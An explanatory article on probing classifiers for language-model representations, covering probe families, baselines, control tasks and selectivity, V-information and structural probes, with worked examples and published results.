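# Probe families and baselines: what a probing result says about linguistic information in a language model's layers

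## What is a probe, and what does its score leave open?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a neural network's input from the network's internal vectors. In work on language models, the property is usually grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Researchers feed text to the language model, record the vectors it computes, and train the probe on those vectors and the correct labels, without changing the model. If the probe labels new words correctly, something in the vectors predicts the property. Most disputes about probing concern what that something is and where it came from.

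*Probing Classifiers*, a critical review (Belinkov, 2022), traces probing to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. By 2016, other researchers had applied the method to the hidden layers of translation systems and, independently, of image classifiers.

### The vectors inside a language model

A language model predicts words from their context. GPT-type models predict the next word from the words before it. BERT predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Google released BERT in 2018, and much of the probing literature is about it.

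Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of rarer words. Each token in the vocabulary has a starting vector, called a word embedding, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The embedding of *bank* is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. This stage is layer 0, before the network has used any context. Each later layer computes a new vector for each token. A word's vector at a given layer is called its representation at that layer.

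Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017). A transformer is a stack of layers (12 in the smaller BERT, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B), and each layer has two parts. For each token, the self-attention sublayer computes a weighted sum of vectors derived from that token and the others, with larger weights where the vectors match better. The feed-forward sublayer is a small network that takes in only the vector at one position. Information from other tokens can therefore reach a position only through self-attention (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*).

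Each sublayer adds its output to the vector it received. If x_i is the vector at position i when it enters a layer, and N is the number of tokens, then

a_i = x_i + Attention(x_i; x_1, …, x_N)

h_i = a_i + FeedForward(a_i)

and h_i goes on to the next layer. In models that read left to right, the attention term covers only positions up to i. The equations omit a normalisation step that rescales the vectors. Current models apply it to the input of each sublayer, whereas the original design applied it after each addition.

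Jurafsky and Martin credit *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) with the idea of the residual stream, a running vector at each position that every sublayer adds to. Old content tends to stay in the stream, so a property that a probe finds at layer 8 may have been there since layer 2.

Several of the early studies used ELMo, a 2018 model with an older design, the recurrent network. It processes a sentence one word at a time, in both directions, and updates a hidden state at each word. It has two contextual layers on top of word vectors built from characters.

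### The linguistic tasks

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate grammatical agreement with the sentence *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, which will also illustrate the usual probing tasks.

In part-of-speech tagging, the probe predicts the category of each word. *Keys* is a plural noun here but a verb in *she keys in the code*, so the word alone does not always determine its category. Two other tasks use the dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to another word, its head. In dependency edge prediction, the probe predicts which word is the head. *The* attaches to word 2, *keys*, and *keys* attaches to word 6, *are*, though some annotation schemes attach *keys* to *table* instead. In dependency labelling, the probe receives both words and predicts the name of their relation, which is "determiner" for *The* and *keys* and "subject" for *keys* and *are*.

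The last two tasks concern a word's lemma and its inflection. The lemma, which some papers call the lexeme, is the dictionary form, such as *key* for *keys* or *be* for *are*. Inflection is the grammatical information that the word's form adds, such as plural or past tense. *Walk* and *walked* share a lemma, while *walked* and *jumped* share an inflection.

### One experiment from start to finish

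Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to models with eight billion parameters, for the lemma and inflection of nouns, verbs and adjectives. Their English text came from GUM, a corpus with hand-checked grammatical annotation.

They ran whole sentences through a model and recorded the residual-stream vector at the target word in every layer. If the tokenizer had split the word, they used the vector of its last piece. The model was frozen, meaning that none of its weights changed. They divided the examples into a training set for fitting the probe, a validation set for choices such as when to stop training, and a test set, used for neither, for computing the score.

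For each layer they fitted two probes. The linear probe multiplies the vector by a matrix W, which yields one weighted sum of the coordinates for each possible label, and the label with the largest sum wins. Its weights have an exact solution,

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where the rows of X are the training vectors, Y has a 1 in the column of each word's correct label and 0 elsewhere, I is the identity matrix, and λ (here 0.01) holds the weights down. Their other probe was an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, which first passes the vector through a hidden layer of 64 units and so can fit relations that no weighted sum captures.

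Repeating the procedure at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. Five points on the linear probe's curves, for an old model and a newer one, show its typical shape (accuracy in per cent, with depth running from the bottom of the stack to the top):

| Model and task | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
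| BERT-Base, lemma | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, lemma | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

A linear probe recovers inflection easily at every layer, but lemmas become harder to recover in deeper layers, drastically so in BERT and only mildly in Llama. Li and Subramani suggest that grammatical features persist because they constrain which word forms can appear, while information about context replaces the identity of the word. They also offer another explanation, that there are far more lemmas than inflections and rare words account for many of the errors. This could well explain why lemma scores are lower than inflection scores, but it does less to explain the 35-point fall within BERT, since the lemmas are the same at every layer.

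### The scores

Accuracy is the share of test words that the probe labels correctly. Many probes output a probability for every label, which cross-entropy takes into account and accuracy does not. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ p over the test words, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. It is measured in bits, and lower is better. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 scores 1 bit for that word, and one that gives 45 tags equal probability scores about 5.5 bits. If two probes both choose the right tag, one with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.99, they have the same accuracy on that word, but the first scores 0.74 bits and the second 0.014.

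Some properties are numbers, such as how many links separate a word from the root of its dependency tree. For these, the probe is a regressor and the usual score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does only as well as guessing the average scores 0. On held-out text, the score can be negative.

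### Four ways to reach 97%

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a linear probe for part of speech on the first contextual layer of ELMo. The probe tagged 97.2% of held-out words correctly. The layer may encode parts of speech by combining clues scattered across the input sentence into a form that a weighted sum can pick out, but the probe's accuracy alone does not establish this.

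But the probe may have learned much of the tagging from its own training data, which was nearly 40,000 correctly tagged sentences. An ordinary tagger could be trained from scratch on the same kind of data. Hewitt and Liang note that a flexible enough probe, given enough examples, can learn any task from a representation that keeps all the information in the input. They designed control tasks, which give each vocabulary word an arbitrary label, to measure how well a probe can do by memorising.

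A probe can also score well by learning each word's usual tag. *Cabinet* is almost always a noun, and *the* is almost always a determiner, so a probe could tag most of the test set correctly from vectors that identified each word but carried no information about the sentence. Hewitt and Liang take this possibility seriously for ELMo, whose first contextual layer is closer to the word vectors than its second.

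Finally, the property may already have been present in an earlier layer. In BERT-Base, the linear probe's accuracy on inflection is 93.4% at layer 0 and 97.7% halfway up, so the probe reaches most of the higher score without the layers in between. A probing result therefore needs a baseline for comparison, such as the same probe's score at layer 0.

All four can be partly true of a single score because, as Belinkov's notation shows, the score depends on the probe, the model, the model's training data and the probe's training data. "Layer 1 scores 97%" mentions only one of these. Belinkov also finds that papers describe a good score as showing the "quality" or "readability" of a representation, or how "extractable" a property is, often without defining these terms. A stricter term is "accessible". A property is accessible to a stated family of probes if some probe in that family can predict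 it from the representation. The same property may be accessible to MLPs but not to linear probes.

A probe may also find information that the model never uses. Belinkov reports that Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as part of speech from a model's representations by repeatedly training linear probes and projecting out what they found. Removing properties with high probe scores did not always make the model much worse at predicting words. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the models' vectors. However, when Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's representations, the model did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. The model apparently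 relied on what that probe had found, but the probe's score alone could not show this.

### Thermometers and craftspeople

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network to measure the temperature at each. Its probes are linear and do not affect the network. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and the score should reflect the layer rather than chance in the probe's training.

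Alain and Bengio probed networks that classify images. In one of them, ResNet-50, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last block. Information about the image's class became easier to use with depth, but its amount did not increase. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality, it cannot hold more information about the class than its input did. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. Both contain the same information, but only the photograph would help a person who needs to run from the lion.

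The argument also applies to text, but in a transformer it holds only for the vectors at all positions taken together. A single position can gain information from other positions in the sentence through self-attention.

Hewitt and Liang reject Alain and Bengio's comparison of a probe to a thermometer. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as their materials. The two papers disagree less than these comparisons suggest, since Alain and Bengio also warned that a probe with too many features to fit could overfit, making its readings meaningless. If one had to choose between the comparisons, I think the difference in setting would matter more. Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers for the same labels the classifiers were trained to predict, and an image classifier's last layer is itself a linear classifier, so a linear probe is the natural measure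 there.

Language models aren't trained to output dependency trees, so nothing in the model determines which kind of probe is the right one to use. The choice of probe also affects the score. On the same ELMo layer, with the same training sentences, Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe found the head of 89.0% of words, and an MLP with two hidden layers found 93.9%.

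## Why do different probes give different answers about the same vectors?

Training a probe means searching a set of functions, the probe family, for the one that best predicts the labels from the vectors. One family may contain a function that predicts them well while another contains none. The size of the difference depends on the task. Hewitt and Liang found a gap of almost five points between probes that predict a word's head, but for parts of speech their MLPs scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe.

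### The main families

Let h_i be the representation of word i. A linear probe for part of speech computes

p(tag | h_i) = softmax(A h_i + b)

where A holds one row of weights per tag, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. An MLP probe with one hidden layer computes

p(tag | h_i) = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁ h_i))

with bias terms left out. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, W₂ and W₁ would multiply out to a single matrix and the probe would be linear again. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 coordinates and the tag set has 45 tags, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights. Hewitt and Liang's default MLP, with 1,000 hidden units, has over a million.

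Finding a word's head requires a score for each pair of words. A bilinear probe uses

score(j is the head of i) = h_jᵀ A h_i

and applies softmax over all the words j in the sentence. It has to multiply the two vectors together. A plain weighted sum of their coordinates, u·h_j + v·h_i, would rank the candidates j in the same order whatever i was, and so would choose the same head for every word in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang's MLP probes for this task join the two vectors end to end and pass them through one or two hidden layers.

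Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed a probe for whole dependency trees. Their structural probe multiplies each vector by a learned matrix B and measures the squared distance between the results:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Training adjusts B until this number is close to the number of links between the two words in the tree. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, illustrates this with *The chef who ran to the store was out of food*. *Store* is right next to *was* in the sentence but four links away from it in the tree, while *chef* is one link away. To turn predicted distances into a tree, the researchers compute the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The usual score, UUAS (undirected unlabelled attachment score), is the share of true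 links that this tree contains, ignoring direction and labels.

*A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) credits Reif and colleagues (2019) with a geometric justification for the squaring. Suppose each link in a tree is a unit step in its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and each word sits at the end of the path of steps from the root. Two words then differ by exactly the steps on the path between them, so by Pythagoras their squared distance equals the number of links on that path. Unsquared distances can't equal the number of links even for three words that share a head, because each pair would have to be 2 apart with the head exactly halfway between them, which is impossible for all three pairs at once.

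The probes described so far read one or two positions at a time. To classify a longer text, a probe has to combine many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several fixed rules, such as averaging a linear score over all positions, taking its maximum, or reading only the last token. An attention probe instead learns where to read:

α_j = exp(q·h_j) / Σ_k exp(q·h_k)

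output = Σ_j α_j (v·h_j)

In an attention probe, the learned vector q determines how much weight each position receives, and v determines what the probe reads there. With several possible labels, v becomes a matrix. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trace this design to Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) and note that the weight on each position depends on the vectors, whereas averaging weights every position equally. An attention probe is therefore non-linear even though it has no hidden layer.

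### Measuring what a family can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the role of the family explicit. Let V be a probe family, X the representation and Y the label. The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest average cross-entropy that members of the family can approach:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that probe f gives to the correct label after reading X, E is the average over the data, and "inf" is the greatest lower bound. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for probes that receive no input and must give the same probabilities every time. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

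I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues require every family to let the probe ignore its input. A linear probe can do so by setting its weights to zero and keeping only the constants b. This requirement ensures that V-information is never negative. For a linear regressor whose errors follow a normal distribution of fixed width, V-information equals R² times the variance of Y, so the score introduced earlier for numerical properties is a special case.

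If V contains every function, the best probe outputs the true probability of each label given the vector, and V-information becomes Shannon's mutual information. How a representation stores information then makes no difference. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Ordinary language-processing programs can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message. In this sense computation can create usable information, so V-information can rise with depth in a network even though the mutual information in a whole layer cannot.

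### A worked example with two bits

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation may have high mutual information with a label even when a linear probe can use little of that information. In the simplest case, the representation has two coordinates, a and b, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The mutual information is 1 bit because the coordinates determine the label, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

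A logistic probe is a linear probe for a yes-or-no label. It computes the score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and gives label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

| a | b | a XOR b | Logistic score s | ReLU(a+b−1) | a + b − 2·ReLU(a+b−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | c | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + c | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + c | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + c | 1 | 0 |

The margin m is s when the label is 1 and −s when it is 0, so a large positive margin means a confident correct answer. The cross-entropy for one case is log₂(1 + e^(−m)). The four margins are −c, w₂ + c, w₁ + c and −(w₁ + w₂ + c), which sum to zero for any weights. Because the cross-entropy curve is convex, its average over the four cases is at least its value at the average margin of 0, which is log₂(1 + e⁰) = 1 bit. A probe with all its weights at zero reaches this minimum, but a probe with no input also has a cross-entropy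 of 1 bit, so the logistic family gains 0 bits over it.

Yet a linear threshold can classify three of the four cases correctly. The rule "answer 1 if a + b is greater than ½" fails only when both bits are 1, so its accuracy is 75%. A logistic probe with the score 2(a + b − ½) makes the same decisions, but it is very confident in the case it gets wrong, so its cross-entropy is 1.44 bits, which is worse than guessing. The choice of probe family therefore also includes how the probe produces probabilities. A probe that could apply the threshold and then choose a separate probability for each side would gain 0.31 bits over guessing.

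An MLP with two hidden units, ReLU(a+b) and ReLU(a+b−1), can gain the whole bit. It can compute a + b − 2·ReLU(a+b−1), which equals the label in every row of the table. The score k(a + b − 2·ReLU(a+b−1) − ½) has a margin of k/2 in all four cases. The cross-entropy approaches zero as k grows, and is below 0.0001 bits at k = 20.

Now suppose a later layer keeps a and b and adds a third coordinate, ReLU(a+b−1), which equals ab when a and b are bits. A feed-forward sublayer could write such a coordinate into the residual stream. The linear probe can now compute the same sum as the MLP, so it also gains 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit at both layers, because the new coordinate is a function of the old ones. Someone who used only the linear probe would report that the later layer had gained a bit, while someone who used only the MLP would report no change, and each would be correct about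 their own probe family.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ran nearly the same test, with two bits hidden in vectors of 64 coordinates. Their linear probe stayed at chance, with an accuracy of 0.501, and a quadratic probe, which may also multiply coordinates together, reached 1.000. They then turned to grammatical agreement, where the probe must decide whether a subject and a verb match in number. This is another XOR problem, since neither word alone reveals whether the two match. Lee and Kondor applied 30 linear probes to each word and trained further probes on the resulting 60 scores. The table gives their results for Pythia-410m, a small open language model, as the chance that the probe ranks a random matching pair above a random mismatched one (0.5 is guessing):

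| Probe on the 60 scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.755 |
| Quadratic with a single product of two weighted sums | 0.955 |
| Quadratic with all products | 0.872 |

In the last result, the family with all products did worse than the family with only one, even though it contains that family. By the definition of V-entropy, a family can never do worse than one it contains, but this holds only if the researcher can find the best member, and training on limited data may find another. Lee and Kondor's full quadratic probe scored at least 0.995 on its training data, a clear sign of overfitting. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on this kind of error that is looser for more complex families and tighter with more examples. A difference between two measured scores can therefore reflect how well training worked for each probe as well as what its family contains.

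### Predicting DeepSeek-R1's answer

Probes can disagree far more than this on current models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave four-option multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They trained probes to predict the model's final choice from its vectors partway through the reasoning. At the best layer, an attention probe was right 87.98% of the time and a linear probe 31.85%, where chance was about 28%. These figures are averages over all positions in the reasoning.

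The two probes differ in their input (X, in the notation of V-information) as well as their family (V), so the gap between them doesn't establish that the model stores its coming answer in a non-linear form. The linear probe takes the vector at one token, while the attention probe can use the vectors at every token so far. Boppana and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference: information about the answer appears at particular tokens and not at every token after them, so a probe applied to an arbitrary token will usually miss it. The single vector may not contain the answer at all, in which case no probe family could extract it from there.

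The attention probe's non-linearity may also have helped, since its weights depend on the vectors. A linear probe on the average of all the vectors would help to separate the two explanations, because it reads every position with equal weight. An MLP that reads one token would test non-linearity on its own. Boppana and colleagues made neither comparison. They compared the attention probe with a single-token linear probe and with an attention probe trained on random labels. *ReLope* (2026), which uses probes to predict whether a model's answer will be correct, controls for the classifier. It applies the same one to a single token's vector and to an attention-weighted sum, so only the pooling differs.

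Training may also account for part of the gap. Boppana and colleagues tuned the learning rate and other settings on the attention probe, then used the same settings for the linear one. The attention probe's accuracy ranged from about 25% to 88% across the settings they tried, so the linear probe might have done better with settings tuned for it. It would be surprising if this explained the whole 56-point gap, but it makes 31.85% a poor estimate of what a linear probe can achieve.

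The probe trained on random labels scored 28.24%. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that the attention probe reads out information rather than computing the answer itself. The inference seems weak to me, because training on random labels could not help any probe, however powerful, answer questions it has not seen. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks avoid this problem because each word has the same label in training and testing.

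### Choosing a family as a hypothesis

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, argue that choosing a probe family means stating a hypothesis about how the representation relates to the property. A linear probe tests whether weighted sums are enough to predict the property, while an MLP tests a looser claim that also allows nonlinear functions. Their scores on the same vectors can differ because they test different hypotheses.

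The structural probe tests whether one matrix B, the same for every sentence, can transform word vectors so that the squared distance between any two words matches their distance in the tree. This is a stricter requirement than a bilinear probe's, which is only to pick out each word's head. Hewitt and Manning expected a deep network probe to recover more of the tree, but they wanted to test the stricter claim.

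They found considerable support for it. On English newspaper text, the probe recovered 82.5% of the links from layer 15 of the larger BERT and 77.0% from ELMo's first contextual layer. From ELMo's layer 0 it recovered only 26.8%, while linking each word to the next recovers 48.9%. Adding an untrained recurrent layer on top of layer 0 raised the probe's score to 59.8%, but inspection showed that the gain came mostly from simple variations on that chain. The trees also needed few dimensions, as increasing the output of B beyond 64 or 128 dimensions brought no improvement. Two studies of newer models, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), still use 64.

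The match is only approximate, however, and some of the errors are systematic. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and the larger BERT. The probes tended to link words that stood close together in the sentence. In simple sentences with adverbs between the subject and the verb, a distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points. For links ten levels down in the tree, the probes did no better than distances between the original vectors, without a learned matrix. Overall they still did far better than those raw distances, so B does capture something about syntax, but the distance it defines doesn't work equally well across the whole tree.

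White and colleagues asked whether a non-linear hypothesis would fit better. They kept the matrix B, and so the number of weights, but replaced the distance with one based on a radial basis function, or RBF:

d_RBF(h_i, h_j)² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ²)

This distance levels off for words that are far apart, and σ determines how quickly. On the last layer of a multilingual BERT, the RBF probe recovered more links than the linear probe in all six languages. The share of links recovered rose from 57.96% to 62.77% for English and from 48.52% to 56.96% for Tamil. Polynomial and sigmoid probes, which are also non-linear, gave no consistent improvement. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly. Pal and Pawar (2024) simplified the non-linear probes in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* and again found the RBF version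 more effective on BERT than the linear one.

But a higher UUAS doesn't support that conclusion. For any given B, the RBF distance increases whenever the ordinary distance does, so both distances rank the pairs of words in the same order. A minimum spanning tree depends only on this order. The two probes therefore build the same tree when they use the same B, so the linear probe could also have produced every tree that the RBF probe did.

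The improvement must then come from how training chose B. The squared RBF distance can never exceed 2, so the probe can't match the long distances in a tree, and training concentrates on which words are close neighbours, which is what UUAS measures. White and colleagues suggest much the same reason why the RBF probe was best at ranking all the distances in a sentence in only two of the six languages. The linear probe may also have been at a disadvantage, because their formula for it uses the unsquared distance, which Hewitt and Manning had found to work less well. Testing the form in which BERT stores trees would require a score that depends on the predicted distances themselves, not just their order.

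White and colleagues also propose that the RBF succeeds because it resembles self-attention. If all the transformed vectors have length 1, the exponential in the RBF formula is proportional to exp(Bh_i·Bh_j/√d) for a suitable σ, where d is the number of dimensions B maps to. BERT's attention weights have the form exp(Kh_i·Qh_j/√d). The resemblance is suggestive, but attention uses two matrices, K and Q, while the probe uses only B, and the transformed vectors need not have equal length.

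Lee and Kondor propose deriving the probe family from a general principle instead of testing one hypothesis after another. They prove that, under certain conditions, two models with identical outputs have final-layer vectors that differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. They argue that such a change of coordinates should leave the probe family unchanged. They also require the family to be simple, meaning that adding two of its probes or rescaling one gives another member, and that a finite number of basic functions generates the whole family. Only polynomials up to some fixed degree satisfy both requirements. Linear probes have degree 1, and the structural probe's squared distance has degree 2.

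Only the simplicity requirement excludes MLPs. An MLP of fixed width is also unaffected by a change of coordinates, because its first matrix can absorb the change. It fails the simplicity requirement because the sum of two such MLPs generally needs twice as many hidden units. Anyone who measures simplicity by the number of hidden units can therefore accept Lee and Kondor's argument about coordinates and still use an MLP. Their proof also covers only the final layer, and they acknowledge that the middle layers, where much probing is done, may need other probe families.

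## Can the probe learn the task by itself?

Hewitt and Liang warned that a strong enough probe can learn a task by itself, given a lossless representation and enough labelled examples. A representation is lossless if different inputs always produce different vectors, so that some function g can turn the vectors h back into words. If the text determines the answers to a task, another function t gives the right answer for each word, given its sentence. Then t(g(h)) solves the task from the vectors, even if the language model has learned nothing relevant to it. A probe family that contains this function can reach a perfect score if training finds it.

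Losslessness is a weak requirement. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, note that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two words in different contexts will almost never have exactly the same vector. Even a network with random weights would normally meet the requirement. In practice, a probe's family and training data limit what it can do. Reconstructing a whole sentence from one vector would take a very powerful probe and an enormous training set. It is much easier to recognise which word a vector belongs to and recall the tag that word had in training.

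### Arbitrary labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how well a probe can do this. A control task has the same inputs and the same possible outputs as a linguistic task, but its correct answers are arbitrary. For part of speech, the researchers take every word type v in the corpus and draw one of the 45 tags for it at random. Common tags come up more often in the draw, so the control tags have roughly the same frequencies as the real ones. The result, C(v), is the correct answer for every occurrence of that word, whatever the sentence. The labels for a sentence x₁, …, x_T are therefore

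C(x₁), C(x₂), …, C(x_T)

The control task for dependency edges needs a different design, because the possible answers are positions in the sentence and sentences vary in length. Hewitt and Liang randomly assign each word type one of three rules, with equal probability: attach the word to itself, to the first word in the sentence, or to the last. The table shows both control tasks for the example sentence. The control labels are invented, and *The* and *the* count as one word type.

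| Word | Real tag | Control tag | Real head | Control rule | Control head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 The | determiner | past-tense verb | 2 | last | 9 |
| 2 keys | plural noun | adverb | 6 | self | 2 |
| 3 to | *to* (a tag of its own) | adjective | 2 | first | 1 |
| 4 the | determiner | past-tense verb | 5 | last | 9 |
| 5 cabinet | singular noun | determiner | 3 | first | 1 |
| 6 are | present-tense verb | singular noun | none (root) | self | 6 |
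| 7 on | preposition | singular noun | 6 | last | 9 |
| 8 the | determiner | past-tense verb | 9 | last | 9 |
| 9 table | singular noun | preposition | 7 | first | 1 |

Labeling *the* a past-tense verb has no basis in English, and the language model never saw these labels, so the probe has to learn them word by word from its own training data. Each word keeps its label in the test set, so what the probe learned still applies there. The best possible score is the share of test words whose type also appeared in training, plus whatever guessing adds for the rest.

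Selectivity is accuracy on the linguistic task minus accuracy on the control task. The researchers train the same kind of probe separately on each task, using the same representations.

### Equal accuracy, unequal selectivity

Hewitt and Liang applied this test to ELMo's first contextual layer, using newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. Their MLPs had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Because of rounding, selectivity can differ by 0.1 from the gap between the accuracies shown.

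| Task and probe | Linguistic task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags, MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tags, MLP with two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Heads, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads, MLP with one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Heads, MLP with two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The MLPs tag only 0.1 points better than the linear probe, but they can also learn arbitrary tags for more than nine words in ten. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLPs' small gain may come from this greater capacity rather than from anything in ELMo. The linear probe also memorises enough to give 71.2% of words the right arbitrary tag, which is possible partly because a few common words make up much of any text.

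For dependency edges, the MLP with one hidden layer learned the random rules slightly better than it learned English syntax. On the real task, it beat the bilinear probe by a much larger margin, 3.3 points. Hewitt and Liang take this margin as a sign that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about trees, and they accept that a researcher might choose an MLP for this task.

The control score shows how much the probe could memorise, which may be far more than it did memorise on the real task. A probe trained on real tags doesn't have to learn each word separately. If the vectors of nouns lie close together, one boundary can separate all of them from the verbs, including nouns the probe has never seen. A selectivity of 26.0 therefore doesn't measure the share of words that the probe tagged with the representation's help.

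### Which limits made probes more selective

Hewitt and Liang then looked for restrictions that would lower the control score without much loss on the linguistic task. They varied the number of hidden units in MLPs and the rank of the linear and bilinear probes' weight matrices. A matrix of rank 10 first reduces each vector to 10 numbers. They also tried smaller training sets, earlier stopping, weight decay (which penalises large weights) and dropout (which sets a random share of a probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step). The table shows the selectivity of the default probes, probes trained with 40% dropout, and probes whose limits Hewitt and Liang picked by hand.

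| Task and probe | Default | 40% dropout | Hand-picked limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 (rank 10) |
| Tags, MLP with one hidden layer | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 (10 hidden units) |
| Tags, MLP with two hidden layers | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 (10 hidden units per layer) |
| Heads, bilinear | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 (weight decay 0.01) |
| Heads, MLP with one hidden layer | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 (weight decay 0.1) |
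| Heads, MLP with two hidden layers | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 (50 hidden units per layer) |

Cutting the tagging MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6% but its tagging accuracy only from 97.3% to 97.2%, so most of the original units were unnecessary for tagging. For dependency edges, weight decay made the MLP with one hidden layer more selective but lowered its accuracy on real heads from 92.3% to 90.5%. Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of nearly 40,000 also made the tagging probe more selective, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general pattern than to learn thousands of arbitrary labels. Training on less data considerably reduced accuracy on dependency edges.

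Dropout was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably make MLPs more selective. At 40%, it lowered selectivity for three of the four MLPs in the table. It worked well for the bilinear probe, raising its selectivity to 16.7. (The paper's text gives this figure for the default probe, but its table shows it is for the probe with dropout.) Early stopping made little difference on tagging, but it made MLPs more selective on dependency edges.

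Researchers normally use dropout to narrow the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data. A control task has no such gap for words that appear in both, because each word keeps the same label. A probe can learn these arbitrary but consistent labels just as it can learn real ones, so a method that discourages overfitting may not discourage learning them.

Counting weights is a poor guide too. With 10 hidden units, the tagging MLP has about 10,700 weights, less than a quarter of the linear probe's 46,000, yet it scores nine points higher on the control task. (One passage in the paper gives 45 units instead, which would make the two probes about equal in size.)

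### Is a less selective probe less faithful?

To see whether selectivity affects the mistakes a probe makes, Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of ten linear probes and ten MLPs on the tagging task. The MLPs were better at distinguishing adjectives from nouns, as in *rental equipment*, where the treebank tags *rental* as an adjective. But they mistook singular proper nouns ending in *-s* for plural ones much more often than the linear probes did. In *Environmental Systems Co.*, for example, the treebank tags *Systems* as singular (NNP), but the MLPs tended to tag it as plural (NNPS).

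Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the MLP detects signs of a plural and of a proper noun separately and then combines them, which a linear probe is less able to do. The MLP would then be adding a distinction that isn't in the representation. Pimentel and colleagues interpret the same errors as an argument for stronger probes. Because the MLP was more accurate overall, they expect the more selective probe to misread the representation more often.

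Neither reading has much support. A linear probe can combine these two features. Let p be 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars, and let q be 1 for proper nouns and −1 for common nouns. Give plural proper nouns the score p + q, singular proper nouns q − p, plural common nouns p − q and singular common nouns −p − q. The correct category then always gets the highest score. Each score is a weighted sum of p and q, which a linear probe can compute, so the difference between the probes must come from how ELMo encodes the features or from how training went. In their reply, Pimentel and colleagues rely on an overall difference of 0.1 points. They also assume that every correct tag reflects something in the representation, which is the point in dispute.

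### The lookup table

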